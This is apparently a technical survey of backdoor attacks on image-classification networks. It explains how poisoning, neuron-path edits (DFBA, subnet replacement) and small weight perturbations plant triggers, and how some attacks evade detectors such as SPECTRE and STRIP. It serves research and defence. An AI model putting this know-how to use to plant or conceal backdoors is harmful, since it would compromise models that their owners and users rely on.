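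The attacker first trains a clean network and finds a trigger, a small change to the image that brings it close to the decision boundary without crossing it. The attacker then adjusts the trigger to make it easier to learn and trains the backdoored network. In the earlier example, suppose the trigger reduces the clean network's margin from 8 to 1. The triggered image must still end up at least 4 units from its clean version, but if the final layer stays the same, the changes to the encoder need to move it only the last half unit.

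*DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also begins with a faint pattern that pushes a clean network towards the target class. It then attaches small extra classifiers to several inner layers and fine-tunes the network on poisoned images, with a penalty on the difference between these classifiers' scores for each image and its triggered version. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, the attack succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 92.25%, compared with 92.33% for a clean model.

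This penalty compares a triggered image with its own clean version, but the two must still differ by at least $m/\|w_t-w_s\|$ at the last hidden layer. The penalty can discourage unnecessary changes in the representation and keep the two versions closer at earlier layers, but it does not by itself make a triggered image resemble the target class. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, 2022) instead forces the representations of triggered and clean images to mix, using a trigger that changes less than 1% of the pixels.

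### Hiding the backdoor with training data alone

An attacker who can only poison data cannot add a penalty to the loss. Qi and colleagues achieve a similar effect by leaving the correct labels on some triggered images. If one triggered truck is labeled "bird" and another is labeled "truck", the network cannot fit both by classifying every triggered image as a bird. The trigger's effect has to exceed the first truck's margin but not the second's, so the network must also use the rest of the image.

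The correctly labelled images, which Qi and colleagues call regularisation samples, also make the attack less successful. The researchers compensate by using a weaker trigger in training and a stronger one at test time. Adap-Blend mixes random pieces of a second picture into the training images and the whole picture into the test images. Adap-Patch puts one of four faint patches on each poisoned training image, then uses two patches at full strength at test time. The variety of training triggers should also keep the poisoned images from forming a single tight group.

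They tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. Each attack used 150 images with the target label, plus 150 regularisation samples for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. They tried activation clustering, spectral signatures, and two later defences, SCAn and SPECTRE, which also look for a separate group among the hidden representations. The four defence columns give the percentage of the images with the target label that each defence removed.

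| Attack | Attack success (%) | Silhouette | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 0.474 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 0.261 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 0.107 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 0.086 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |

Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary Blend attack, so their failure against Adap-Blend is weak evidence that the new method is stealthier. The SPECTRE results are stronger evidence because it caught almost all the poisoned images in both ordinary attacks.

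To check whether the choice of patches explained the result for Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues used the same patches without the regularisation samples. SPECTRE then removed 94.7% of the poisoned images, up from 0%. For Adap-Blend, the regularisation samples and the use of different triggers for training and testing both mattered. When the attack had no regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images. When it had these samples but used the same trigger for training and testing, SPECTRE removed 28.0%, and the attack's success rate before any defence was only 52.1%.

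Adding more regularisation samples hid Adap-Blend better but weakened it. Its success rate was 89.0% with no regularisation samples, 74.1% with 200 and 56.5% with 450. With 200, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images. Using fewer poisoned images did not hide the ordinary Blend attack as well, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of them when there were only 50.

The attacks were less well hidden in other settings. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the poisoned images for Adap-Blend and 53.3% for Adap-Patch. On German traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 74.4% of the poisoned images for Adap-Patch, along with about a quarter of the clean images, and the attack succeeded only 63.1% of the time. Both attacks became much easier to detect on CIFAR-10 when the number of images with the target label rose to 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that with so many examples,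 the network learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the regularisation.

Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that some difference remains even in the favourable cases. They used the known labels to find the flat boundary that best separated clean from poisoned images, and the two groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks but still had different distributions. This test is stricter than any practical defence could apply, because a defender does not have those labels. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone can remove the difference completely, and state that attackers who control training have already done so. The Rand index of 0.642 for adversarial embedding suggests that such attackers do not always succeed.

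Although Adap-Patch hid its representations, another kind of defence could still detect it. STRIP mixes other images into an input and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. It caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered test images. The attacker could reduce this to 5.3% by using a single patch at test time, but the attack then succeeded on only 25.6% of images.

### Feature-space triggers

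The name "feature-space attack" may describe only an attack's trigger, not whether the attack hides its hidden representations. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the name for attacks in which the difference between an image and its triggered version varies from image to image. The paper's own attack, DFST, uses a generator to make photographs look as if they were taken at sunset, which changes each photograph differently. Blend also fits this definition, because mixing in a second picture changes a dark pixel differently from a bright one.

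Cheng and colleagues found that a network trained on DFST's poisoned images might learn a simple shortcut, such as a purplish tint, that strongly activates a few neurons. They identify those neurons, generate images with the simple feature that activates them, and retrain the network on those images with the correct labels. After several rounds of this "detoxification", fewer neurons respond strongly to the trigger, particularly in the early layers. Across three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three on traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 97.8% to 99.9% of triggered images after the initial poisoning, and success remained high during detoxification.

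The correctly labelled images resemble the regularisation samples in Adap-Patch, but here they discourage particular simple features. Qi and colleagues list DFST among the attacks that build latent inseparability into the training objective, although its retraining does not compare the distributions of clean and triggered representations. Cheng and colleagues report that three model scanners failed to detect DFST, but these scanners look for suspicious neurons, unusually small triggers or unusual outputs, not for a separate group of poisoned images.

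### Which weight changes does hiding require?

Hiding triggered images among the target class requires a broad change in how the encoder responds to them. If the trigger added the same vector to every hidden representation, triggered trucks, cats and ships would still differ from one another and form separate groups. If the target class is birds, the representation of a triggered truck must lose its truck features and gain bird features, while that of a triggered cat must lose different features. The trigger's effect therefore has to depend on the rest of the image, and it has to work for every class the attacker wants to redirect.

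This does not establish how many weights must change, because a single weight early in the network can affect many later activations. An attacker could build a trigger detector that switches off the usual features and replaces them with a fixed set typical of birds. Besides the detector itself, that might need only about one new connection for each number in the hidden representation. But all triggered images would then have the same representation, so they would stand out among real birds, whose representations vary. Reproducing that variation requires a more elaborate change, though not necessarily to most of the weights.

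Over thousands of steps, ordinary training changes almost all of a network's weights. The update to each row of the final layer is proportional to the prediction error for that class, and a softmax probability is never exactly 0 or 1, so every row changes wherever the layer's input $z$ is not zero. Backpropagation also adjusts the encoder's weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step.

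Many weights also change in BadNets, which does not try to hide its hidden representations, and in a clean network trained for longer. With Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, the attacker does not choose the weights. The victim trains the network from scratch, which would change nearly all of them even without poison. These changes therefore come from ordinary training rather than from making the attack stealthy.

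A penalty on the hidden representations changes the direction and size of the updates, but most of the weights would change even without it. In adversarial embedding, the penalty directly affects only the encoder, because the discriminator takes its input before the final layer. The penalty doesn't limit how unusual the weights look, and Tajalli and colleagues found only modest agreement between footprints in the representations and in the weights.

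To isolate the effect of hiding, a researcher could train two backdoored networks from the same starting weights, with the same images in the same order, and add the penalty to only one. Comparing their weights would show how much the penalty changed them, which a comparison with a clean model cannot show. The result would apply only to that way of training. An attacker who froze most of the network might still be able to hide the triggered images by changing the remaining weights.

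## How can changing a few neurons be enough?

An attacker who edits a finished model can leave almost all of it unchanged. The attacks in the previous section tried to make triggered images look like clean ones inside the network. But if the attacker only wants the wrong label, the trigger has to raise the target class's score by more than the true class's lead. A narrow path of neurons from the input to the output can detect the trigger and add that amount, and large networks usually have neurons to spare.

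### A path to the target class

Suppose the attacker takes over one neuron, or one channel, in each hidden layer and disconnects this path from the rest of the network. The target class's score before the softmax is then

$$s_t(x)=s_t^{0}(x)+g\,r(x)$$

Here $s_t^0$ is the score the network would give the target class without the path's neurons, $r(x)$ is the output of the last neuron on the path, and $g$ is the weight that connects that neuron to the target class. If the stop sign class leads the target class by 8 without the path, and the trigger makes $g\,r(x)$ equal to 20, the target class wins by 12. On a clean image, $r(x)$ should be zero, so the path adds nothing to the score.

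Cao, Jia and colleagues prove in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that if an image does not activate the backdoor path created by their attack, DFBA, the backdoored network gives the same output as a copy of the network without the neurons on that path.

The edit can therefore lower clean accuracy only if a clean image activates the path by accident or if the path took over neurons that the network needed. Cao and colleagues backdoored ten networks across five datasets and ran all the clean test images for each dataset through them. A clean image activated the path in only one of 185,260 tests. Clean accuracy still fell by between 0.02 and 2.7 percentage points, so nearly all of that loss must come from losing the neurons that the path took over.

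### Spare capacity

Changing a few neurons reduces accuracy only slightly because most neurons in a large network matter little on their own. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin switched off the filters of a convolutional network one at a time. For about 90% of the filters, accuracy fell by less than 5%.

In *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on a CIFAR-10 network, removing one neuron at a time from a layer of 128 near the output. For 85 of the neurons, removal changed none of the network's answers on 1,000 images. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of them, and usually fewer than 1%.

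Wider layers have more neurons that the network can do without. Tyukin and colleagues trained 100 networks on handwritten digits for each of several layer widths, then removed neurons with the weakest outgoing connections. Removal left every answer unchanged in over 90% of cases when the layer had 400 neurons, and in over 60% when it had 10. When removal did change a narrow network's answers, it tended to do much more damage than in a wide network.

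The results for DFBA fit this pattern. A small digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons lost 0.98 points of accuracy when one of them was used for the backdoor path, while a larger convolutional network lost 0.02 points on the same digits. The biggest losses, 2.6 and 2.7 points, were on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Cao and colleagues suspect that a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be useful on such a complex task.

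### Why the signal needs amplifying

A detector that ignores clean images can give only a weak signal. In DFBA, the first neuron on the path responds only to the part of the image where the trigger goes. Its output works out as

$$r_1(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda-\sum_{n}|w_n(x_n-\delta_n)|\Big)$$

where $x_n$ are the pixel values in that area, $\delta_n$ are the trigger's values, and $w_n$ are the neuron's weights. A perfect match gives $\lambda$. Any patch whose weighted difference from the trigger is $\lambda$ or more gives zero. Lowering $\lambda$ makes accidental activation less likely but also weakens the response to the trigger.

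The path makes up for this by multiplying the signal at each later layer. By default, Cao and colleagues amplify a first-layer response of 0.1 to 100, a factor of 1,000, which takes only about 2.2 per step over nine steps. In their tests on handwritten digits, a larger $\lambda$ eventually allowed clean images to activate the path and lowered clean accuracy. Too little amplification lowered the attack success rate.

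Amplification is also necessary because the path has only a single channel through which to outweigh all the evidence for the true class, which reaches the final layer through many channels. The same amplification contributes to DFBA's large footprint, and pruning can remove the standard version of the attack.

Cao and colleagues also estimate how often a random image would match the trigger. If the 16 values in a small patch were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with $\lambda$ and all the weights set to 1, the chance would be at most

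$$\frac{2^{16}}{16!}\approx 3\times10^{-9}$$

This limit is higher than it needs to be, because every value in DFBA's trigger is either the lowest or the highest possible. Pixels can therefore differ from the trigger in only one direction, which removes the factor $2^{16}$ and lowers the chance to about 5 in 100 trillion.

Neighbouring pixels in real images often have similar values, however, so they are not independent. For example, a plain white square would be a poor trigger for photographs of house numbers because some of them already have a white corner, so Hong and colleagues used a blue square on that dataset. The single accident in 185,260 tests is therefore better evidence than the formula.

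A single neuron can be enough to detect the trigger. *HAMLOCK* (2025), an attack that changes both the model and the hardware, alters one neuron in the first layer so that its activation separates triggered images from clean ones. DFBA needs the other neurons on its path to carry the signal to the output.

A path that stays inactive on clean images is also hard to remove by further training. If a neuron outputs zero and small changes to its weights would not alter that, the gradient of the training loss with respect to those weights is zero. Cao and colleagues prove that retraining on images that do not activate the path leaves its weights unchanged. The proof covers only updates from the loss, so weight decay would still shrink the weights a little. On CIFAR-10, DFBA's success rate was still 100% after retraining, compared with 88% for the handcrafted attack.

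### Three ways to build the path

Subnet replacement, handcrafted backdoors and DFBA all use this principle, but they require different knowledge.

| Attack | What it takes over | What the attacker needs | Trigger pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet replacement | A very narrow network inside the full one, often one channel wide | The architecture and a few unlabelled clean images, but not the weights | Chosen freely |
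| Handcrafted backdoor | A few convolutional filters and 3–10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer | The weights and 50–250 clean images | Chosen freely, or optimised for deeper networks |
| DFBA | One neuron or channel per layer, except the output layer | The weights, but no images | Determined by the network's weights |

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes subnet replacement, an attack designed for someone who can overwrite part of a model on another person's device but cannot run or analyse the model first. The attacker trains a tiny network in advance to give a high output for the trigger and almost zero for clean images. This network then replaces a part of the victim's model with the same width. In VGG-16, the tiny network takes up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity.

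The attacker does not know the weights, so they cannot tell which channels the model can do without. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated each attack ten times. On CIFAR-10, they attacked ten separately trained models of each design, and on ImageNet, they replaced ten different parts of the same model. The table gives the medians.

| Dataset | Network | Attack success (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
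|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.7 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.7 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.7 | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.9 | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100 | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.9 | 13.56 |

The success rate is almost the same in every case, but the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the network. VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet-40 have wide layers, so one channel is a small part of each layer. MobileNet-V2 is compact and has much less spare capacity, and a user who tested it would probably notice a drop of 9 or 14 points. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the median loss of 0.24 points is a better guide to what an attacker could expect than the 0.02 points given in the paper's introduction.

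An earlier version of the attack was less reliable. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on ten VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10 and reported an average success rate of 96.0% and an average loss of 0.31 points.

Even a network one channel wide can learn to recognise a trigger in varied conditions. Qi and colleagues trained some of their replacement networks on triggers with simulated changes in brightness, position, angle and size. They then photographed the trigger in real scenes, including on a T-shirt and through a beer glass, and the backdoor still worked. These were selected examples, so they do not establish a success rate.

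In the handcrafted attack, the attacker uses access to the weights to choose which neurons to take over. Hong and colleagues use a small set of clean images to find neurons the model doesn't need, and prefer those that already respond differently when the trigger is present. They then strengthen that difference from layer to layer, spreading the signal across several neurons in each.

In tests on four datasets, including handwritten digits and faces, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 92% to 91%, and a checkerboard trigger succeeded 97% of the time. A ResNet18 stayed at 92% accuracy, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The attacker optimised the trigger for each network.

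Hong and colleagues also compared their handcrafted attack with ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10. The handcrafted attack reached 100% success with 50 clean images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images to do about as well. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports that about 75 poisoned images were enough on the same dataset, so the advantage may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The images also serve different purposes, because the handcrafting attacker only examines them, while the poisoning attacker has to get them into the victim's training set.

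DFBA needs no images because it derives the trigger from the weights of the first neuron on the path. The attacker still chooses the trigger's size and position. Cao and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on all ten networks they tested. Clean accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.68 for ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 loss is less than half the loss from subnet replacement on the same architecture, but it comes from a single random choice of neurons. Editing ResNet-101 takes less than a tenth of a second on a GPU.

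Cao and colleagues directly compared DFBA with the handcrafted attack on a handwritten-digit network that started with 96.5% accuracy. DFBA lowered accuracy to 95.5% and succeeded every time. The handcrafted attack lowered it to 95.3% and succeeded 94.6% of the time, even though they gave it 10,000 images. Hong and colleagues, who designed the handcrafted attack, had reported 100% success on the same dataset, so the difference may partly reflect the network or the settings.

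All three attacks must carry a signal through the network without interference, which is harder in some designs. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that a direct copy of DFBA fails on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The transformer tested in *DF-LoGiT* makes its decision from a separate summary vector, so a strong signal in the trigger's patch must also reach that vector.

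### A theorem about one neuron

Tyukin and colleagues calculate how likely a single added neuron is to escape notice. The neuron takes in the hidden representation and adds its output to one class's score. The model's owner has a secret set of $M$ test inputs and knows what the original model returned for each. The attack succeeds if the score changes by no more than $\varepsilon$ on every secret input and by at least $\Delta$ on the trigger. With a ReLU neuron, $\varepsilon$ can be zero, so the owner's test would show no difference.

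The trigger in this theorem is one particular input that the attacker prepares. Very similar inputs also activate the neuron, but the attacker cannot activate the backdoor on an arbitrary image by adding a patch to it. The theorem therefore covers a narrower kind of backdoor than the ones DFBA and subnet replacement create.

The theorem assumes that the hidden representations of all the secret inputs lie within some distance $R$ of the origin, and that the attacker knows such an $R$. The attacker picks the point at distance $\delta R$ from the origin in a random direction, with $\delta$ at most 1, and must then find an input whose representation is within $\alpha\delta R$ of that point. Another setting, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1, and the neuron is stricter when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. The theorem also requires $(1+\alpha)\delta\le1$, which keeps the trigger within distance $R$ of the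 origin, and $\gamma(1-\alpha)\delta>\alpha$, which limits the error.

If the hidden representation has $n$ dimensions, the attack then succeeds with probability at least

$$1-\frac{M}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\cdot\frac{(1-\varphi^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{\varphi}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions. The number $\varphi$ equals $\gamma\delta$ if the attacker hits the chosen point exactly, and is smaller otherwise. The formula does not depend on how the secret inputs are arranged within the distance $R$, because the attacker's direction is random.

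For example, with 200 dimensions, 2,500 secret inputs, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=1/3$, an attacker who hits the point exactly has a guaranteed chance of success of about 98%. Tyukin and colleagues also give a slightly sharper version of the formula, which guarantees 95.6% for $\alpha=0.01$ but only 10.5% for $\alpha=0.05$. For $\alpha=0.10$ it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. They get a stronger result by assuming that the secret inputs are random and that their representations do not bunch together too much. For one choice of how much bunching to allow, this result guarantees 88.6% for $\alpha=0.10$.

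As in DFBA, a strict neuron needs strong amplification. In units where $R$ is 1, the trigger in this example exceeds the neuron's threshold by only

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\delta^2=\tfrac12\times0.1\times\tfrac19\approx0.0056$$

The neuron has to multiply this by 9,000 to raise the score by 50, the value Tyukin and colleagues used in their experiments. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes accidents rarer but requires even larger weights.

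### Why the dimension of the data matters

A simplified case shows where the theorem's strength comes from. Suppose the hidden representations of clean images are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The neuron activates when a representation $z$ projects beyond $d$ on a fixed direction $u$ of length 1. For $d$ below 0.707, or $1/\sqrt2$,

$$\Pr(z\cdot u>d)\le(1-d^2)^{n/2}$$

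To see why, draw lines from the centre of the sphere to every point beyond $d$. These lines fill a cone with a rounded end, and the cone's share of the ball's volume equals the probability. For $d$ in this range, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-d^2}$. In $n$ dimensions, that ball has $(1-d^2)^{n/2}$ times the volume of the original.

With $d=0.5$ and $n=200$, the limit is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in 10 trillion. With $n=20$, it is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The exact probability for 20 dimensions is lower, about 1%, but that is still about 100 accidental activations in a test set of 10,000 clean images.

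Whether clean inputs activate the neuron therefore depends on the effective dimension of the data, the number of directions in which the representations vary. If a layer has 200 neurons but the representations of clean images vary in only 20 directions, and the trigger lies within those 20, the calculation for $n=20$ applies. An attacker would do better with a direction in which clean representations don't vary. But the trigger must be the representation of a real input, and the network may not produce any representations in that direction. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the attacker can produce a representation close to a point in any chosen direction.

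This assumption is hard to meet in practice. In the CIFAR-10 network that Tyukin and colleagues tested, the hidden representation had 128 numbers, but on average only about 9 were non-zero for any one image. Different images can use different neurons, so the effective dimension of the whole dataset may be higher than 9, but the attacker had far fewer than 128 directions to work with near any given image. Of 20 attacks with an added neuron, 13 succeeded. An attack counted as a failure if the neuron activated on even one of 1,000 secret images, so some of the seven failed attacks might have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

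Tyukin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension more directly in experiments with handwritten digits. The hidden representation had 200 numbers, and they normally used those that were non-zero for the image on which they based the trigger. All 20 attacks succeeded when they added a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when they replaced an existing one. When they limited the attack to about 30% of the main directions in which representations varied near that image, 10 attacks succeeded with an added neuron and 8 with a replaced one.

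They then doubled $\delta$ from 1/3 to 2/3, which moved the trigger further from ordinary representations, and the success rates returned to 20 and 17 out of 20. The simplified case predicts a recovery of about this size. Doubling $\delta$ raises the threshold $d$ from 0.3 to 0.6, so $1-d^2$ falls from 0.91 to 0.64. Since $0.91^{4.7}$ is about 0.64, the higher threshold can make up for a nearly fivefold cut in dimension, and the cut here was a little over threefold.

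## Is a small weight change one that touches few weights, or one that moves them little?

Researchers use "small" in both senses, and one edit can be smaller than another in one sense and larger in the other. Subnet replacement and DFBA change few weights, some of them by a lot. Fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned data changes nearly all the weights, mostly by tiny amounts.

### Four measures of a weight change

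Let $\theta$ be the weights of the clean reference model, $\theta'$ those of the backdoored one, and $\delta=\theta'-\theta$ the change. Three of the measures are norms of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L0 norm counts the weights that changed, however small the change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two models' weights. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single weight. The Hamming distance counts the stored bits that differ.

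Take a network with 10 million weights. Edit A moves 1,000 of them by 1 each, and edit B moves every weight by 0.001. The table also includes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which some attacks use as a penalty.

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (share of weights changed) | 0.01% | 100% |
| L1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times1\approx31.6$ | $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}\times0.001\approx3.16$ |
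| L-infinity | 1 | 0.001 |

Edit A changes 10,000 times fewer weights than Edit B, but Edit B is ten times smaller in L2 norm and a thousand times smaller in L-infinity norm. The L2 norm squares each change, so a few large changes can contribute more than millions of small ones.

Changes as small as those in edit B can matter because a neuron adds up the contributions of all its inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1. Raising one weight by 1 raises the neuron's sum by 1, and so does raising all 1,000 weights by 0.001. If the small changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by only about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times0.001\approx0.03$. Training can set the signs so that the changes add up on triggered inputs.

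The L2 and L-infinity norms also depend on the scale of the weights. A change of 0.001 is half of a weight of 0.002 but a negligible part of a weight of 2. Many comparisons therefore use the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original weights.

### Keeping every weight close to its original value

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, set the attack budget as an L-infinity limit, $\varepsilon$. The attacker, who has a trained clean model and its training data, fine-tunes the model to give triggered inputs the target label and to reproduce the clean model's predictions on all other inputs. After each step, the method pulls any weight that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The limit applies to each weight separately, so the attacker can change all of them without penalty.

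Garg and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, using a blacked-out patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. Their success rate includes images already in the target class, so its baseline is about 10%.

| Limit on each weight | ResNet-20 clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-20 success (%) | ResNet-56 clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-56 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.48 | – | 93.27 | – |
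| 0.002 | 86.82 | 18.11 | 89.34 | 75.39 |
| 0.005 | 87.27 | 90.62 | 91.95 | 99.92 |
| 0.01 | 89.76 | 99.78 | 92.23 | 99.99 |
| 0.02 | 90.03 | 99.95 | 92.52 | 99.98 |
| None | 90.21 | 99.98 | 92.89 | 99.99 |

A limit of 0.01 was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time on both networks. A tighter limit reduced both clean accuracy and attack success. At 0.002, ResNet-20 lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy and the backdoor barely worked. Garg and colleagues suggest that under such a tight limit, training settles on weights that favour the backdoor and handle ordinary inputs less well. The deeper network needed less movement per weight, probably because it has more weights to move and because small changes in one layer build on those in earlier layers.

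The same edit can look small or large depending on the norm. With each weight's change limited to 0.005, the relative change in ResNet-20 was 0.23% in L-infinity, 4.20% in L2 and 5.96% in L1. The L-infinity figure compares the largest change with the largest weight in the network, which must be about $0.005/0.0023\approx2.2$, far larger than most weights. The L1 figure means that the average change was about 6% of the average weight's size. Some of the text classifiers in the same study changed much less. In a convolutional one, attacks with a limit of 0.01 had success rates of 92% to 100% with a relative L1 change below 0.2%.

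An L-infinity limit is partly meant to disguise the backdoor. Converting a model to a less precise number format changes its weights slightly, and Garg and colleagues argue that a backdoor made of equally small changes could be mistaken for rounding error. Whether 0.005 is small enough depends on the layer. An 8-bit format divides the range of a layer's weights into 255 steps, and rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. That is about 0.002 if the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, and almost 0.009 if they run from −2.2 to 2.2. Rounding the backdoored model could also erase some of the attacker's changes.

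### Why a backdoored model can lie near a clean one

In the last row of the table, the weights could move any distance, yet the relative L-infinity change for ResNet-20 was only 2.19%, which means no weight moved by more than about 0.05. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern more generally. When an attacker starts from a clean model, ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data nearly always leaves the weights close to where they began, even with no limit on their movement.

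Their explanation begins with the shape of the loss. A fully trained clean model sits at a low point of the loss on clean data, where the gradient is zero. A small change $\delta$ therefore raises that loss only by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The model has never trained on triggered data, so the gradient $g$ of the loss there is not zero, and the same change alters that loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. If there are $\eta$ poisoned examples for every clean one, the attacker wants to minimise

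$$\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta+\eta\,g\cdot\delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta=-\eta H^{-1}g$. The change follows the directions that help the backdoor, and goes furthest along those where the clean loss is flat. Suppose the backdoor works once the loss on triggered data has fallen by $\Delta$. To first order, the attacker can get there by moving a distance of at most

$$\|\delta\|_2\approx\frac{\Delta}{\|g\|\cos\phi}$$

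where $\phi$ is the angle between $g$ and $H^{-1}g$. If the loss has to fall by 5, the gradient has length 10 and the cosine is 0.5, the distance is $5/(10\times0.5)=1$.

Zhang and colleagues identify two conditions that keep this distance small for a simple linear classifier, and BadNets satisfies both. The trigger must be strong, and it must use features that vary little in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. The weights for a blank corner have little effect on the classifier's output for clean inputs, so the attacker can change them without affecting that output much.

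A nearby solution is useful only if training finds it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that the time to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance, and that training rarely leaves a wide, flat low point once it settles there. Fine-tuning should therefore reach a nearby backdoored solution long before a distant one.

The formula for the distance drops higher-order terms, which is safe only if the change is small. It also gives an upper limit on how far the attacker must move the weights, whereas a defender would want a lower limit. The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.72% and measured every distance from that clean model, including those of networks that started from random weights.

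They also tested a method of their own, logit anchoring. A logit is a class score before the softmax. On each clean input, the method adds a penalty of

$$\sum_i (s'_i-s_i)^2$$

where $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the scores that the clean and backdoored models give class $i$. Two models can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes, and the penalty discourages that. The last column of the table gives this sum, averaged over clean inputs.

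| Starting weights and data | Method | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 distance | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 640 images | BadNets | 97.63 | 93.58 | 1.51 | 1.387 |
| Clean model, 640 images | Logit anchoring | 97.28 | 94.41 | 1.33 | 0.356 |
| Clean model, all images | BadNets | 99.35 | 94.79 | 2.11 | 0.998 |
| Clean model, all images | Logit anchoring | 99.32 | 94.93 | 2.23 | 0.371 |
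| Random, all images | BadNets | 99.57 | 94.74 | 44.10 | 1.428 |
| Random, all images | BadNets with L2 penalty | 97.89 | 94.50 | 1.45 | 0.932 |

When BadNets used all the training images, the backdoored network ended at a distance of 2.11 from the clean model if training started from that model, and 44.10 if it started from random weights. The two backdoored networks had almost the same accuracy and attack success rate. Most of the 44.10 therefore comes from the starting point, and two clean networks trained from different random weights would probably also be far apart. Even from a random start, adding a penalty on the distance brought the network to within 1.45 of the clean model and lowered attack success by less than two points.

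Anchoring made the backdoored model behave much more like the clean one. With 640 images, it also moved the weights slightly less, but with all the images it moved them slightly more (2.23, compared with 2.11 without anchoring). So two models can agree closely on clean inputs without having especially similar weights.

The number of weights changed is a separate measure from the distance they move. Zhang and colleagues included an earlier method, neural network surgery, which was originally reported to change at most one weight in 100,000 on CIFAR-10. The other methods they compared, including BadNets, changed weights throughout the network. With 640 images, the straight-line distance from the clean model was 1.45 for surgery and 1.51 for BadNets, so this distance hardly distinguishes the sparse edit from the dense one.

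Models that started from clean weights were harder to repair. Fine-tuning on clean images completely removed the backdoor from the model that started from random weights, partly removed it from the BadNets model that started from clean weights, and failed to remove it from the anchored model. A stronger defence, which also used a second clean model as a teacher, removed almost all of each backdoor. Distance in the weights does not fully explain these differences, since anchoring mainly changes how the model behaves on clean inputs.

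### Changing as few weights as possible

Some attackers have a practical reason to limit how many weights they change. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) studies a malicious chip that swaps in altered weights while it runs a model. The chip has little memory, so the backdoor must replace very few weights. The attacker retrains only the final layer, with a penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_p$ on the weight change $\delta$ added to the loss. The paper compares $p=0$, 1 and 2.

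The L0 penalty adds the same amount for every changed weight, so it penalizes one very large change less than two small ones. The L2 penalty penalizes large changes heavily and favors many small ones. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to each change and falls between the other two. After training, Warnecke and colleagues also prune the changes, keeping only as many of the largest as are needed for the backdoor to succeed 90% of the time.

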